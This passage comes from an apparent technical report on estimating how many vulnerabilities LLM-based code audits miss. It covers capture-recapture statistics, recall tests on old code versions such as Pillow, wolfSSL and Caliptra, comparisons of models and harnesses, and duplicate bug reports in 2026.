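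Later passes can test earlier estimates. For Pillow, the published averages for a typical pair of passes give a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of about 176 locations. The steps of the yield curve imply that an average set of three passes has about 54 singletons and 42 doubletons, which gives a Chao2 estimate of about 207. Ten passes found 243, so both estimates were too low by at least 36. For Caliptra, a typical pair of runs gives an estimate of about 20, but five runs found 25. The estimate of 302 uses more data but could also be too low.

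Wu and colleagues warn that 302 is the number of locations the model could report under their rules and filters, not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow. Nobody has confirmed the 243 locations. Estimating the number of real vulnerabilities requires a table of confirmed findings.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* has overlap data, but only for two runs of each configuration. If both runs report the same number of findings, the Lincoln-Petersen estimator implies that together they found 4*J*/(1 + *J*)² of the total, where *J* is the Jaccard index. The lowest index in the study, 0.35, gives 77%, and the highest, 0.83, gives 99%. Both percentages are probably too high, since both runs tend to find the easy vulnerabilities, which inflates the overlap.

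Other attempts to apply these methods to model output are recent. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima on VSAT, a system that estimates the completeness of language-model audits of web applications by treating each of several audit "lenses" as a separate catch. The paper also cites a project that used several model judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. The project's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

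### Whether model passes meet the assumptions

An auditor can meet some of the conditions for these estimates by design. For instance, the code must stay the same, which the auditor can guarantee by running every pass on the same commit. Fixing bugs between passes is particularly harmful because it removes the "marked" bugs, the ones an earlier pass found. If engineers fixed everything pass A reported before pass B started, the passes would share no findings and the estimate would be enormous or impossible to calculate.

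Fixes may also make other bugs easier to find. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of vulnerabilities in C files that contained one, but only 39% in files that contained nine. Current models may not have this weakness to the same degree. If a model does have it, its chance of finding a bug depends on the other bugs in the file, so subtracting the number of fixes from an estimate made on the old version isn't enough to update it.

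Passes must also have no memory of earlier results. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that learn to avoid traps or to seek them out for the bait. In the earlier case, if passes B and C skipped known bugs, the bias-corrected estimate would rise from 12.2 to 40. Notes that draw later passes back to the same code would lower the estimate.

Correct matching is harder to guarantee. Theodoro tested overlap estimates on the logs of AI agents, where the true number of actions was known and each log had lost some of its records. When records were matched by exact identifiers, the 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test environments. When software matched records by what the action did, the intervals contained it only 89% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Matching vulnerability reports by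 description resembles the second method, and Mjolnir's 10-line rule could merge distinct findings or miss duplicates.

Bugs are clearly not equally easy to detect. The spread of counts on Pillow is evidence of this, and *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* found that repeated trials varied substantially more than a simple model with fixed probabilities predicts, although it tested only vulnerabilities that models detect inconsistently. A partial remedy is to estimate each group of similar bugs separately. Microsoft recommends counting one class at a time, such as memory errors or cross-site scripting. Bugs within each group then differ less, but each estimate is based on fewer findings, so this approach suits only large audits.

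Independence can fail in two ways. First, findings within a pass may not be independent of each other. On Pillow, verdicts tended to change in whole batches, so several singletons could come from one decision. This doesn't necessarily shift the estimate, but it makes the interval from 273 to 361 too narrow. In Theodoro's tests, losing log records in blocks of 12 reduced the share of intervals containing the true value to 56%. Basing the interval on the variation between sessions made it 2.5 to 3 times as wide and restored the share to 95%.

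Audit passes run in fresh sessions make separate random choices, but they share a model, a prompt and a harness, so they tend to find and miss the same bugs. Shared misses can make the estimated total much too low. In Theodoro's main experiment, intervals computed from two logs whose relays went down together contained the true count in only 10 of 277 usable runs, and the estimates were about 54 actions too low on average. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system, raised this to 269 of 277 runs.

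Changing the model may not provide an equally different kind of record. Paina and colleagues sorted bugs into 33 types and found that all the agents they tested reported a similar mix, which was quite different from the mix of bugs people found and fixed. Giving each pass a different speciality can cause the opposite problem. If one pass looks for injection flaws and another for missing permission checks, they will share few findings however thorough they are, and the estimate will be too high. Any method that treats specialised passes as repeated samples of the same bugs runs this risk.

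An auditor can show how much an estimate depends on independence by varying the odds ratio, which measures whether a bug that one pass finds is more likely to appear in the other. For two passes, the estimated number of unreported bugs is

odds ratio × (only in A × only in B) / in both.

Lincoln-Petersen sets the odds ratio to 1. For passes A and B, this gives 2 × 2 / 4, or one unreported bug. An odds ratio of 2 gives two unreported bugs, and an odds ratio of 4 gives four, which would bring the total to 12 bugs. The data from two passes can't show which odds ratio is right. In the program with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, the correct odds ratio is about 39, far higher than most people would try.

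### What inspection and fuzzing research found

Stephen Eick and colleagues were the first to apply these methods to software inspections by human reviewers, in the early 1990s. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. Theodoro cites their work and a 2004 review of ten years of research, by Håkan Petersson and colleagues, to support the claim that the method breaks down when reviewers' findings depend on one another.

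*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested capture-recapture estimates on requirements documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA had each searched the documents alone, so the study could combine their results into every possible team of a given size and compare the estimates with the true totals. The estimates were typically too low. No method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and even the better-performing jackknife had a median error of more than 27% for teams of three.

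With four or five inspectors, the best methods had median errors of 5% to 16%. All of them allowed defects to differ in how hard they were to find, which mattered more than allowing inspectors to differ in skill. Chao's estimators were usually closest to the truth but occasionally produced extreme overestimates. Chao's estimator for defects of varying difficulty also failed for about 5% of five-person teams because no defect had been found by exactly two inspectors. The study therefore recommended the jackknife for teams of four or five.

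Later work didn't settle on one estimator. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 inspectors and favored a different family of estimators, based on the share of total detectability that the defects already found account for. For repeated model passes, four is probably a minimum rather than a safe number, because passes of one model share most of their blind spots, whereas human inspectors bring different experience to a document.

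Occasional extreme errors are a problem even when the average error is small, because an auditor has only one estimate and can't tell whether it is extremely wrong. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, addressed this by switching between capture-recapture and the detection profile method. The detection profile method sorts defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a falling curve and extends it until it drops below half an inspector. On the three-pass example, an exponential curve gives a total of 12. The combined procedure was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme errors in their data.

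In *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection*, Padberg concluded that both approaches were too unreliable for practice and instead built intervals from past inspections with known totals. In a test on 16 inspections, the average error was 6.6% for one half of the data. The method rejected its estimates for the other half as unreliable. A team that repeatedly audits similar projects could do something similar with old versions whose vulnerabilities have since been found, though the totals would omit any that remain unknown.

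Fuzzing suits these statistics better because it provides millions of samples instead of three or ten. In Marcel Böhme's *STADS* framework, each test input is a sample, and each distinct program behaviour, such as a new path through the code, is a species. The number of singletons divided by the number of inputs estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. If the fuzzer has found no bugs, the first bug would be a new behaviour, so this ratio is an upper limit on the estimated chance that the next input will trigger one.

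Even in fuzzing, the estimate can be unreliable when earlier results influence later ones. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to produce later inputs, so the chance of reaching a given behaviour changes during the run. An audit harness that uses old reports to direct new searches has the same problem, and it produces far fewer samples from which to detect it.

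## What repetition cannot reach and what a different pass adds

Repeated passes tend to miss the same flaws, so their overlap can't show how much a setup misses. To measure that, the auditor needs a list of real flaws from another source.

### Auditing an old version of the code

Hindsight can supply the list. The auditor runs the audit on an old version of the program, then checks how many of the vulnerabilities that maintainers have fixed since then appear in the results. A fair test has five steps:

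1. Collect the flaws that maintainers fixed after the old version, using release notes, security advisories or the commit history.
2. Keep only those that became public after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.
3. Confirm that each flaw already existed in the old version, and locate the code responsible.
4. Give the agents only the old version, with no later commits and no web access.
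5. Run the normal audit and compare its findings with the list, using a match rule chosen in advance.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on old versions of Firefox, the model reproduced a high percentage of the known vulnerabilities, but the company couldn't tell how far to trust this result because the training data might have included some of them. MacDonald and colleagues took more care to avoid this problem with Caliptra. They went through all 295 commits that followed a March 2026 release of its core firmware and kept 34 bugs that maintainers fixed in April or later, after the training cutoff of both Gemini models in the test. Since published cutoffs are approximate, they also ran simpler agents on the same models, because any memory of the bugs from training would have helped those agents equally.

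Checking that each flaw was already present in the audited code also matters. Paina and colleagues traced 3,345 later-fixed bugs to code in their old snapshots, then dropped 844 because the bugs themselves weren't there yet. If they had kept those, about a quarter of the list would have counted as misses, even though no audit could have found them.

Testing on a short list of known bugs can give a misleading picture of how much a system finds. Wu and colleagues first compared systems on nine known flaws in wolfSSL, and two of the systems found none. On a longer list of 64, the same two found 15 and 3. Even a list of 34 bugs gives only a rough estimate. A system that finds 17 of them has an estimated recall of 50%, with a plausible range of about 34% to 66%.

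The list is also incomplete, and its gaps aren't random. Paina and colleagues' benchmark lists 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed within 18 months, and the researchers estimate that the number will reach 5,200 to 5,900 within five years. Bugs that nobody notices will never be added. The agents also tend to find different kinds of bugs than maintainers do. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing support for some variant of an input made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes. The best single run found 20.8% of the listed bugs, but its recall on all the bugs in the code could be higher or lower.

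The bias can be in the opposite direction if a similar AI system found the known flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested models on 95 public vulnerabilities, all found by the AI tools of their employer, the security company AISLE. A model will probably do better on flaws that another model has already found than on those that only people have found.

An older alternative is to plant flaws in the code and count how many the audit finds. If it finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated recall is 75%. If it also finds 30 real flaws, the estimated total of real flaws is 40. The auditor knows every planted flaw, and none of them can be in the training data. But the calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, and they may be much easier. MacDonald and colleagues cite work by Rostami and colleagues in which language models detected flaws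 planted for hardware security competitions. The models did this by comparing versions of the code, without reasoning about security. Planting realistic flaws is also awkward to automate, because models often refused to write new vulnerabilities in MacDonald and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

### Where the audit lost Pillow's vulnerabilities

A single recall figure doesn't show whether another pass would help. To find out, the auditor has to trace each known flaw through the harness and note where it disappeared, as Wu and colleagues did for the 21 vulnerabilities in their old version of Pillow.

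| What happened | Vulnerabilities | Could an identical pass find them? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covered this type of weakness | 8 | No |
| The rules failed to select the place for another reason | 6 | No |
| The filter removed the place | 2 | No |
| The model judged the place but never reported it in ten passes | 1 | Perhaps |
| The model reported it in at least one of ten passes | 4 | Yes |

A typical pass reported one of the five vulnerabilities that reached the model, for a recall of about 5%. Ten passes had a combined recall of 19%, and the maximum possible in this setup is 24%.

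Repetition therefore worked well on the five it could affect. If each pass had a one-in-five chance of reporting each of them, ten passes would find about 4.5 on average, which is close to what happened. After ten passes, running the same audit again could find almost nothing more among these 21.

Finding the other 16 vulnerabilities requires changes to the harness. A stronger model wouldn't help, because it would receive the same list of places to judge. The Chao2 estimate of 302 locations doesn't include these 16 either. Switching off the filter would recover at most two of them and more than triple the number of places for the model to judge, from 9,010 to 30,594 before duplicates are removed. Adding rules looks more worthwhile, since eight of the losses came from types of weakness that no rule covered.

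Other harnesses can lose bugs at the end, during review. Mjolnir's reviewer closed eight of the known Caliptra bugs that its agents had found with Gemini 3.8 Flash and two of those found with Gemini 4 Argon, leaving 10 and 17 of the 34 known bugs, respectively. One of the eight had a public vulnerability record. Another pass might save some of the closed bugs if the reviewer's decisions vary from run to run, but MacDonald and colleagues ran this test only once per model. If the reviewer keeps rejecting the same bugs for the same reason, the auditor has to change the reviewer's instructions or use another reviewer.

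### Flaws that every system missed

Wu and colleagues' wolfSSL test compared whole systems, each with its default settings. They ran two versions of their own scanner, BugStone-E2E, and security harnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Visa.

| System | Model | Known flaws found (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| BugStone-E2E | gpt-5-mini | 33 |
| BugStone-E2E, both versions combined | gpt-5-mini and Kimi-K2.5 | 35 |
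| OpenAI's Codex harness | GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's open-source harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |
| All systems combined | | 43 |

BugStone-E2E's lead may come partly from its longer lists. Its two versions reported 103 and 70 findings, while Codex reported 52 and the other two harnesses no more than 26 each. BugStone-E2E also builds its rules from vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026, a period that overlaps with wolfSSL's later fixes. Some of the flaws in the test could therefore have helped shape the rules, unless the researchers removed them.

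The combined result is more useful to an auditor because the three outside harnesses found eight flaws that neither version of BugStone-E2E reported, even though each harness found fewer flaws overall. No system found the remaining 21.

Four of those 21 were in hand-written assembly code and a header file, which none of the harnesses could read. Another was a mistake in how wolfSSL encrypted a series of messages. The encryption method needs a different number, called a nonce, for each message, and repeating one can expose the contents. No single call looks dangerous, so an agent has to compare what the program does for one message with what it does for the next. BugStone-E2E's rules point to risky function calls and can't express that comparison.

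The two Mjolnir scans of Caliptra missed similar flaws. Argon found all five bugs with public vulnerability records and 12 of the 22 that maintainers had fixed without such a record. Flash found four of the five and six of the 22. Neither scan's final list included any of the seven hardening fixes, such as erasing secret keys from memory after use. The agents had noticed a few of these, but the reviewers closed them. In Argon's scan, they did so because an attacker would have no way to read the memory, so the scans missed these fixes partly because of a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

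Most of the ten unrecorded bugs that both scans missed depended on an outside standard or on what the hardware does across a restart. For example, one of Caliptra's encryption modes uses a key with two halves, and the US government's FIPS 140-3 standard requires the halves to differ, but the firmware didn't check this. The code looks normal to a reader who doesn't know the standard, and Mjolnir's agents had no web access to look it up. Giving the agents the relevant standards might help with such bugs, though MacDonald and colleagues didn't test this.

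In HoF-Bench, the share of vulnerabilities that models missed varied widely by programming language. Simecek and colleagues ran ten small, inexpensive models four times each and told them which files to examine, which makes the task considerably easier. In runs where the models also received a short security briefing on the code, they collectively missed none of the 24 JavaScript vulnerabilities, two of the 26 in PHP and nine of the 45 in C. Simecek and colleagues suggest that untrusted data usually enters web applications at a point visible in the files under review, whereas many of the C flaws depend on conditions that build up over many function calls.

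"Missed by every system" means every system in the test. AISLE's own tools had discovered all 11 vulnerabilities that the ten models missed, so some AI system could find them. Without the briefing, the models missed 16.

### How much a second model adds

*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports an apparently large benefit from changing models. The study covers 18 reviews from one software team, each by two to four models working independently. A person, with help from a Claude model, reconciled their reports into a list of 154 real defects of all kinds. On average, one provider's models had found 33.6% of these. Adding a second provider raised coverage to 57.1%, a third to 74.6% and a fourth to 88.7%.

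The starting figure is too low, though, because it counts a defect as missed even if the provider's models never reviewed the code that contained it. If two providers each review half of a program and find every defect in their half, this measure gives 50% coverage for one provider and 100% for two, although neither caught anything the other overlooked. On the code they reviewed, seven of the eight models in Stone's study found between 47% and 64% of the defects. A second opinion clearly helped, since 87 of the 154 defects were each found by only one model, but the curve exaggerates the benefit.

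Stone also had no repeated reviews by the same model, so the study can't show that a different model adds more than another run would. The typical overlap between two providers was a Jaccard index of about 0.37. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* ran each model twice, and the overlap between the two runs was as low as 0.35 for one model. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but two models can overlap this little even if they differ no more than two runs of the same model do.

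Mjolnir's results on Caliptra's runtime firmware allow a fairer comparison. MacDonald and colleagues ran three models three times each, and the runs left 44 distinct issues open: 35 from Argon, 16 from Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5.5, with some reported by more than one model. Of the 44, 36 were reported by only one of the three models, which suggests that the models find very different issues.

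Judging by the published counts, Argon found seven or eight of Flash's 16 issues, about half. More runs of Flash would have found no larger a share. Across every way of splitting the five Flash runs on this firmware into three and two, the group of three reports about 18 issues on average, and the other two runs find only seven of those.

Argon alone found 27 or 28 of the 36 issues that came from a single model, and the review stage probably explains many of them. All three models proposed similar numbers of candidates, but the first review closed only 47% of the findings it received with Argon, compared with 71% with Flash and 97% with Sonnet. Flash's auditors may also have noticed some of Argon's extra issues, which Flash's reviewer then rejected. Most of the extra issues seem to be real, since maintainers confirmed 10 of the 12 Argon findings they sampled.

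Argon found 17 of the 34 known Caliptra bugs, including all 10 that Flash found. Adding Argon to the Flash scan therefore gained seven known bugs, but an auditor who had started with Argon would have gained none by adding Flash.

A fair comparison of repetition and variety keeps the number of passes the same, as Simecek and colleagues did in HoF-Bench. Four passes with the best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities. One pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, even though the other three models were weaker. Going from one pass to four with the same model added roughly 12 to 20, so most of the gain came from running more passes. Mixing models added a little more and can also cost less. The advantage of three may be slightly overstated, because the researchers knew which models had done best when they chose the four.

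Larger comparisons often don't control for the number of runs. The 24 configurations in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* found 265 confirmed security vulnerabilities between them, while the strongest configuration found only 160, but the first total comes from 48 runs and the second from two. Only 38 of the 265 were found by just one model, so most of the vulnerabilities that the strongest configuration missed could each be found by at least two other models.

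Models also tend to struggle with the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran Luna nine times and looked at how often other models found each known bug. Another model found a bug 87% of the time if all nine Luna runs had found it, but only 5% of the time if none had. They would expect 12% to 17% in the second case if the other models' successes were unrelated to Luna's. A new model can still add findings, because 5% of 2,000 missed bugs would be 100 bugs.

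### When the models share a list of places to check

On Pillow, other models found almost nothing that ten passes with gpt-5-mini had missed. Wu and colleagues gave the same 8,115 candidates to several other models, once each. One gpt-5-mini pass covered 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, 78% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 72% of GPT-5.6 Luna's. Ten passes covered 97% to 99% of each model's findings, and at most four findings were unique to any one model.

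The shared list probably explains much of this. BugStone-E2E's rules specify both the place and the suspected weakness, so the models can differ only in their verdicts, and most of the candidates were not borderline. Agents that search freely can also differ in where they look and what they look for.

The figures for single passes fit this explanation. On this list, two gpt-5-mini passes shared about 79% of their findings and one pass shared 78% with GPT-5.5, so using the stronger model was much like running gpt-5-mini again.

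All four of these models come from OpenAI, so similar training could also explain the agreement. The wolfSSL test provides a partial check because its second model, Kimi-K2.5, comes from a different company, Moonshot AI. Given the same 6,099 candidates as gpt-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 added two known flaws to the 33 that gpt-5-mini had found. The three outside harnesses, which selected where to look on their own, added eight more. They also used different models, which may explain part of the gain, but we would expect this pattern if the candidate list were the main limit.

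The 97% to 99% also measures agreement between models, not recall. GPT-5.5 and the ten small-model passes could agree on all 8,115 candidates and still miss the 16 known vulnerabilities that were not among them.

An auditor can check for this effect before paying for many passes with a new model by running the old model twice and the new one once. If the new model's list overlaps with an old one about as much as the two old lists overlap with each other, the new model's pass amounts to another repetition, and changing the harness is more likely to produce different findings.

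### Changing where and how the agents look

Some changes to the harness matter far more than another run. When Paina and colleagues asked Luna to audit a whole repository in one session, it found 0.9% of the known bugs. Splitting the same repositories into 740 small groups of files, with a separate session for each, raised this to 5.8%. Adding detailed instructions, a description of the project and a map of which functions call each other raised it to 7.6%. Increasing Luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, mainly because the model reported more than three times as many findings. That is a bigger improvement than Muse Spark 1.3 gained from five runs instead of one.

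A new pass can also look where earlier ones spent little time. Cloudflare uses its grid of code areas and attack types to track where agents have searched. About ten attack types are built in, including injection, memory corruption and timing leaks, and the agent that maps each repository can add more to suit the project. The grid below shows invented counts of completed search tasks for the server with the `copy_field` helper.

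| Code area | Memory corruption | Missing permission checks | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts (`auth.c`) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Files (`files.c`) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Images | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Further passes of the same kind would probably keep looking for memory errors, since the agents have spent most of their effort there so far. But the ownership flaw in `reset_password` belongs in the empty cell in the first row. Cloudflare's gap-filling agent would find that cell and create a task to look for missing permission checks in `auth.c`.

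A full cell shows that an agent has looked there, but the agent may have missed flaws. One of Pillow's known vulnerabilities reached the model in ten passes and never appeared in a report. A grid also doesn't cover attack types that aren't on it. The eight Pillow vulnerabilities with no matching rule are like a missing column, so filling more cells would not reveal them. Flaws that involve several areas at once don't fit neatly in any cell.

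Cloudflare also creates tasks that the grid would miss. An agent that notices something suspicious outside its assignment can start a second agent to investigate, and these investigations make up about 9% of all tasks. Another agent traces flaws in shared code to the other repositories that use that code and starts new searches there. When Cloudflare changes a prompt, it runs the new version on a repository it has set aside and checks whether the number of covered cells changes. This tests how widely the agents search, but testing how well they find flaws would require a list of known flaws.

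### Giving a pass the earlier findings

An auditor might also give the next pass a list of earlier findings and tell it either to avoid those bugs or to look for similar ones. The two instructions would lead to very different searches. Asking for more bugs like the `copy_field` overflow should turn up other copies without a length check, but it would probably draw attention away from the ownership flaw.

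The evidence here is mostly practical experience. In *We Had 13 Engineers Spend Three Months Finding Vulnerabilities with LLMs*, Picard (2026) describes how engineers at the security company Teleport gave a model an existing finding and asked it to search other parts of the code for similar ones. This worked well as long as the engineer understood the original flaw well enough to judge whether the new cases were exploitable. Picard doesn't compare this method with a pass that started without an existing finding.

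Stone also gives a reason to keep passes separate, warning that models converge when they see each other's output, which would remove the variety that makes a second model useful. The study didn't measure this. One stage of Cloudflare's harness does the opposite and rewrites waiting prompts after failed validations and repeated misses, but Cloudflare doesn't report how many bugs that stage adds. MacDonald and colleagues list learning across scans as future work.

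A simple, direct test would be to run three ordinary passes, then three more without the list and three with it, at the same budget, and count the new confirmed findings from each group. Using an old version with known flaws would also show whether the list helps the model find flaws that ordinary passes never report. Each group needs several passes because single runs vary so much, as Mjolnir's five Flash runs on Caliptra did under the same instructions.

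### Firefox and a newer model

Picard's team designed its reviews so it could repeat them whenever a better model came out. Firefox shows why that can be worthwhile. In February 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 of the browser's C++ files. In two weeks they found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Two months later, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 security bugs found by a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 180 of those were high severity. The wider effort found bugs that had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years despite extensive automated testing and human review.

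The two numbers don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that the newer model was 12 times as good. Anthropic's 22 came from a larger set of 112 reports, while Mozilla counts individual bugs and often groups several under one public identifier. In Firefox 150, three identifiers covered 316 bugs that Mozilla had found internally by various methods.

The search had changed as well. Anthropic's team began with the browser's JavaScript engine, then moved to other areas. Mozilla later built its own harness on its existing testing systems and ran many agents in parallel on files selected by hand and by automated signals. In its first experiments, Mozilla looked for ways to escape the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. More than 100 people contributed code to the overall effort.

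Mozilla also ran this harness with Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos Preview, and says the older model found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities, including some that required complex reasoning. So at least part of the increase came from a better harness and a larger search. Mozilla credits both the models and the improved methods. Of the 423 security bugs it fixed in April, roughly 37 came from the same pipeline with models other than Mythos Preview. Mozilla doesn't say how much computing time each model received.

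Separating the two effects would require running Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with the same harness, Firefox version and budget. Several runs of each would be best, because another run of Opus 4.6 would also have found bugs that its first missed.

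## Checking whether a finding is already known to others

A finding that is new to an audit can already be known to others. Suppose the maintainers of the server with the `copy_field` helper added a length check last week. An auditor working on an older commit can still find the overflow, confirm it with a demonstration and give it a row in the incidence table. The flaw is real in that commit, but reporting it would waste the maintainers' time because they have already fixed it.

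| New to | Where to look | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The audit | The incidence table | Flaws that a wrong merge has hidden |
| The project | Tickets and later commits | Private tickets |
| The public | Advisories and vulnerability records | Fixes released without an advisory |
| Other researchers | Nowhere directly | Anything they haven't reported |

### Tickets, commits, advisories and training data

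The auditor should start with the project's tickets, including closed ones, because the maintainers may have already rejected the claim. The search needs a rule for what counts as a match, and function names will usually work better than titles. The auditor won't be able to see some reports, though. The Linux kernel has a private list for security reports, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* notes that reporters can't see what others have already sent there.

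The next check is whether a later commit has already fixed the bug. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* warns that a significant part of the reports concern bugs that developers have already fixed. It asks reporters to check, at the very least, that the code hasn't changed since the version they audited. Comparing code can miss a fix made elsewhere. If the maintainers had added the length check at each of the five calls, `copy_field` itself would look untouched. Running the demonstration on the newest version is a better test. If the demonstration no longer works, the auditor can look for the commit that stopped it.

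The third check covers the advisories and public vulnerability records of the project and of any library whose code it has copied. A finding that resembles an old advisory may still be new, because fixes can be incomplete. Stenberg (2026), the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that when curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately give them to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes.

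Finally, the model may have learned about the bug in training. That doesn't affect whether the bug needs fixing, but a remembered bug is poor evidence that the model can find unknown ones. The auditor can compare the date the flaw became public with the model's training cutoff, as MacDonald and colleagues did for Caliptra. A harness can also give the model public knowledge directly. In a May 2026 scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model, the agents used curl's own file of past vulnerabilities to guide a search for variants, according to the scan report that Stenberg quotes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

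### Duplicate reports in 2026

None of these checks can show whether another researcher has found the same bug but not yet reported it. The evidence that this is common comes mainly from maintainers who receive two reports of the same bug.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a public security mailing list in April and May 2026, includes reports of duplicate findings. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issue during the embargo, the period when the finder and the maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel maintainer, saw duplicates from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The kernel documentation now describes bugs found with AI as surfacing among several researchers at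 once, often on the same day.

The only rate comes from Douglas Bagnall (2026), who said that "maybe a third of valid security bugs" at Samba, a file-sharing project, had more than one report. This is an impression, without counts or dates, and it describes bugs, not reports. If a project receives 40 valid reports about 30 bugs, with two reports for each of ten bugs and one for each of the others, a third of the bugs have more than one report, but only a quarter of the reports repeat an earlier one.

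Bagnall also thought that each invalid report was wrong in a different way. If that holds generally, a second report from outside is good evidence that a bug is real, and better than a second run of the same setup. The 25 runs that all reported the harmless database query shared a prompt and a family of models. Two unrelated reporters who use the same model with similar prompts could also make the same mistake, so a duplicate still needs checking.

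One participant on the list, posting as ROI AI (2026), disagreed, having seen little evidence of duplicates. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If each report had a one-in-four chance of being a duplicate, as in the example above, a dozen reports would contain no duplicates about 3% of the time. But the project may have fewer people looking at it than Samba does, or its maintainers may not have reached the reports yet. ROI AI added that any duplicates would be a useful signal of what to fix first.

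Stenberg's account of curl includes evidence of both duplicate and new findings. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) lists very detailed duplicates among the signs that nearly all reporters now use AI. His October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), attribute the duplicates to more than one person running the same tools. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that someone else would probably have found them anyway. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. That breakdown has no category for duplicates, so most of the 41 genuine problems were presumably new to the project, even though many people and AI systems search curl's code every day.

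Companies that handle reports in bulk have better data, but the figures they publish don't measure how many reports are duplicates. HackerOne runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Pearson and Russchen, in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, say that its matching agent suggested at least one possible duplicate for 92% of the reports it processed, but not all of those reports were necessarily duplicates. Ellis (2026), citing a Microsoft talk in *Needle problem?*, reports that Microsoft receives around 10,000 submissions a month and that the share with nothing to fix peaked at 42% before falling to 24%. Ellis, who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, explains that platforms triage for customers they can't name and have commercial reasons to be careful with every statistic.

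By March 2026, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Chrome stronger with every update*. Google then changed its reward programme to favour bugs that add to what it finds internally. An outside auditor of Chrome is therefore competing with Google as well as with other outsiders to find bugs first.

### Rediscovery before language models

Researchers studied independent rediscovery well before 2026, mainly because governments that keep vulnerabilities secret for their own use want to know how soon someone else will find them. Two studies from 2017 estimated very different rediscovery rates.

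In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties had found it independently, and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year. In Chrome, about 13% were rediscovered within 60 days.

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart analysed a private collection of about 200 exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities. They estimated that outsiders find and publicly disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in such a collection within a year.

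The definitions explain part of the gap. The RAND study could count a second discovery only if it became public, so it missed anyone who found the same flaw but didn't disclose it. *Taking Stock* relied on records of heavily studied projects, where two people are more likely to look at the same code.

Samba's "maybe a third" is higher than either rate, but Bagnall gives no time period, and a single project may be unusual. The speed of rediscovery is a more convincing sign of change. Before language models, someone else found about one in eight Chrome vulnerabilities within two months of the first finder. Kernel maintainers now see repeats within days, but they don't say for how many of their bugs, so the size of the increase is still unknown.

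### Why duplicates say little about the remaining bugs

One could treat each outside researcher as a pass and apply the overlap estimators. In the example with 30 bugs, 20 are singletons and ten are doubletons. With many reporters, Chao2 would add about 20² / (2 × 10) = 20 unreported bugs, for a total of 50.

A published fix, however, ends the chance of a second report. Suppose that reports of any given bug arrive at random, on average once every 30 days. If maintainers publish a fix 12 days after the first report, about a third of bugs will get a second one in time. If they publish it after three days, about a tenth will. The 30 bugs would then include 27 singletons and three doubletons, and the faster fixes alone would raise the estimate of unreported bugs from 20 to about 120.

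Delays in reporting raise the risk of duplicates. The curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, to give its maintainers a rest. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg expected a much higher risk of duplicates once reporting resumed, because people would have had a month to find the same bugs without being able to report them.

A published fix can also lead to duplicate reports of a different bug, because several researchers may read the fix, search for similar mistakes and find the same neighbouring bug. Since they all started from the same clue, the duplicates are little evidence of how easy the bug was to find without it.

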